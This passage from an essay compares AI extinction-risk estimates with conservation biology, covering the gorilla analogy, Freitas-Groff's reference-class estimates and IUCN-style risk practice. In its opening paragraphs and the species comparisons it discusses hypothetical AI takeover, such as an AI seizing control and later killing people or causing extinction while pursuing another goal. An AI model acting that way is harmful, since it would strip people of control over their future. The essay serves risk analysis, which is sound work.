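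The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any method and at any speed. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of nine million surrendered. The same proportion of the world's population would be about a million people. The group also pointed out that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods people have already thought of.

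The objection about control is strong, because an AI that already governed the world would have most of what Vermeer's team thinks an AI would need. The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker, because the Dutch surrendered expecting most of their people to live, and a population that knew it faced extermination would have less reason to give up.

It is also uncertain whether an AI would need to aim at extinction to cause it. Vermeer's team concluded that it would in their three scenarios. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out an argument that a powerful enough AI could cause extinction while pursuing some other goal, because people depend on their bodies and environment and couldn't stop the AI from changing them. But the paper's version of the argument covers only the limit of extreme optimisation, so it doesn't indicate how powerful an AI would have to be or when such an AI might exist.

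### What humans did to other species

The best-known comparison between AI and endangered animals puts humans in the position of the animals. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on our choices, mainly because we are more intelligent. If machines become much more intelligent than people, our survival might depend on the machines' choices. Nick Bostrom made the comparison in his book *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it the second species argument.

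Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence isn't always enough to gain control over another species. People will also control much of the process that creates AI, whereas gorillas had no control over how humans evolved.

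The comparison supports the idea that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one, even one that means it no harm. It is weaker evidence that the less capable species will die out, since gorillas are still alive, and it doesn't provide a rate or a date for either outcome.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the rate at which species die out when a more capable one arrives.

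| Newcomer | Animals affected | Share that die out |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Megafauna genera | 67% |
| Humans | Megafauna species | 50% |
| Humans | All mammal species, over the next century | 16% |
| Average great ape species | Megafauna species | 6.3% |
| Average introduced mammal predator | Bird species | 0.6% |
| Average primate species | Megafauna species | 0.1% |

The 50%, 6.3% and 0.1% figures all come from the fact that half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff divides the 50% by eight to get 6.3% if all great apes count as highly intelligent newcomers, because the seven species other than humans caused no known extinctions. If all 450 primate species count, dividing by 450 gives 0.1%.

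It also matters which species go extinct. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, compared with about seven expected at the natural rate. Those 543 are only 1.8% of the species evaluated.

The human rows in the table all describe a single newcomer, so hundreds of extinct species provide only one example of a newcomer's effects. Even if half of the megafauna species died out, it doesn't follow that half of all such newcomers would wipe out any particular species. Humans also differ from mammoths in ways that might matter, such as being able to discuss the danger in advance.

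A dated forecast requires a further assumption about how fast AI would act, which fossil evidence does not supply. Freitas-Groff considers two. If AI caused extinctions as slowly as humans did, the risk in its first ten years would be practically zero. If the harm depended on the amount of computation performed, AI would have about a 25% chance of matching the whole human toll on megafauna in that time.

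Past inventions are another possible reference class. If n threatening inventions have caused no human extinctions, a common statistical formula puts the risk from the next one at 0.5/(n + 1). With seven such inventions the risk is 6.3%, and with 81 it is 0.6%. Freitas-Groff's estimates cover almost the same range. The result depends on which inventions count as threatening. The historical record also could not include an invention that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

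Freitas-Groff combines several reference classes in different ways and puts the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AGI would control is much higher, from 5% to 60%.

Freitas-Groff calls the work a "rough, non-academic exercise", says it involved many subjective choices and doesn't consider the figures final. The species-based estimates might be too low, because a superintelligence could improve itself, or too high, because people may be able to design it. The extinction estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,600, so they don't narrow down the risk much. But they show that people who get a high figure from reference classes are probably relying on what humans did to other animals.

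### Judging one's own extinction

Even an accurate extinction probability would mean something different to humanity than to a conservation agency, because the agency looks after many species and doesn't face extinction itself.

- An agency protects 1,000 species, each with an independent 10% chance of extinction. It will almost certainly lose between 70 and 130 of them.
- Humanity has a 10% chance of extinction. It will lose everyone or no one.

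An agency responsible for 100 endangered species can plan around the average loss across all of them. There is only one humanity, so people have to decide how averse they are to a small chance of losing everything.

People also have to decide how much the timing of a catastrophe matters. An agency that only wants a species to exist in a hundred years can ignore whether the danger comes at year 5 or year 95, but the difference matters to people who might die at year 5.

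AI might cure the diseases of the people it endangers, whereas the rats that eat an island's seeds do nothing for its trees. Conservation agencies do weigh costs, but these are costs to people, such as the income farmers lose when a forest becomes a reserve. Vermeer argues that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, but this goes too far. In Jones's model of a one-time decision about AI, a society with γ = 2 values faster growth but still refuses any extinction risk above 4.9%.

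Measures of a species' survival also leave out most harm to individuals. Even if Profile 3's catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, humans could still be classified as Least Concern, because the population would have fallen by much less than the 30% that can make a species Vulnerable.

### What carries over

Several habits of conservation biologists are useful for estimating AI risk because they don't depend on the cause of extinction. One is to state a time period with every probability. The IUCN also allows longer periods for animals that breed slowly. AI forecasters could similarly tie some periods to the technology, for example by estimating the chance of extinction within five years of the first superintelligence as well as by a calendar date.

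Biologists also use population thresholds well above zero. Vermeer's team warned that the survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, so a fall to a few million people could be nearly as dangerous as extinction. Loss of control needs a separate threshold.

The IUCN estimates risk separately from deciding what to save first. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. All of these could be worth doing even if AI is unlikely to cause extinction, depending on their cost and how much they reduce the danger.

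Finally, conservation biologists expect a warning to change what happens, as it may have done for the Mauritius kestrel. A forecast of an AI catastrophe could lead governments to restrict the technology, or companies to hurry before the restrictions arrive. Forecasters should therefore record what they expect people to do. If governments impose strict controls and no catastrophe has happened by 2036, that will be poor evidence against a 10% forecast made on the assumption that governments would do nothing.
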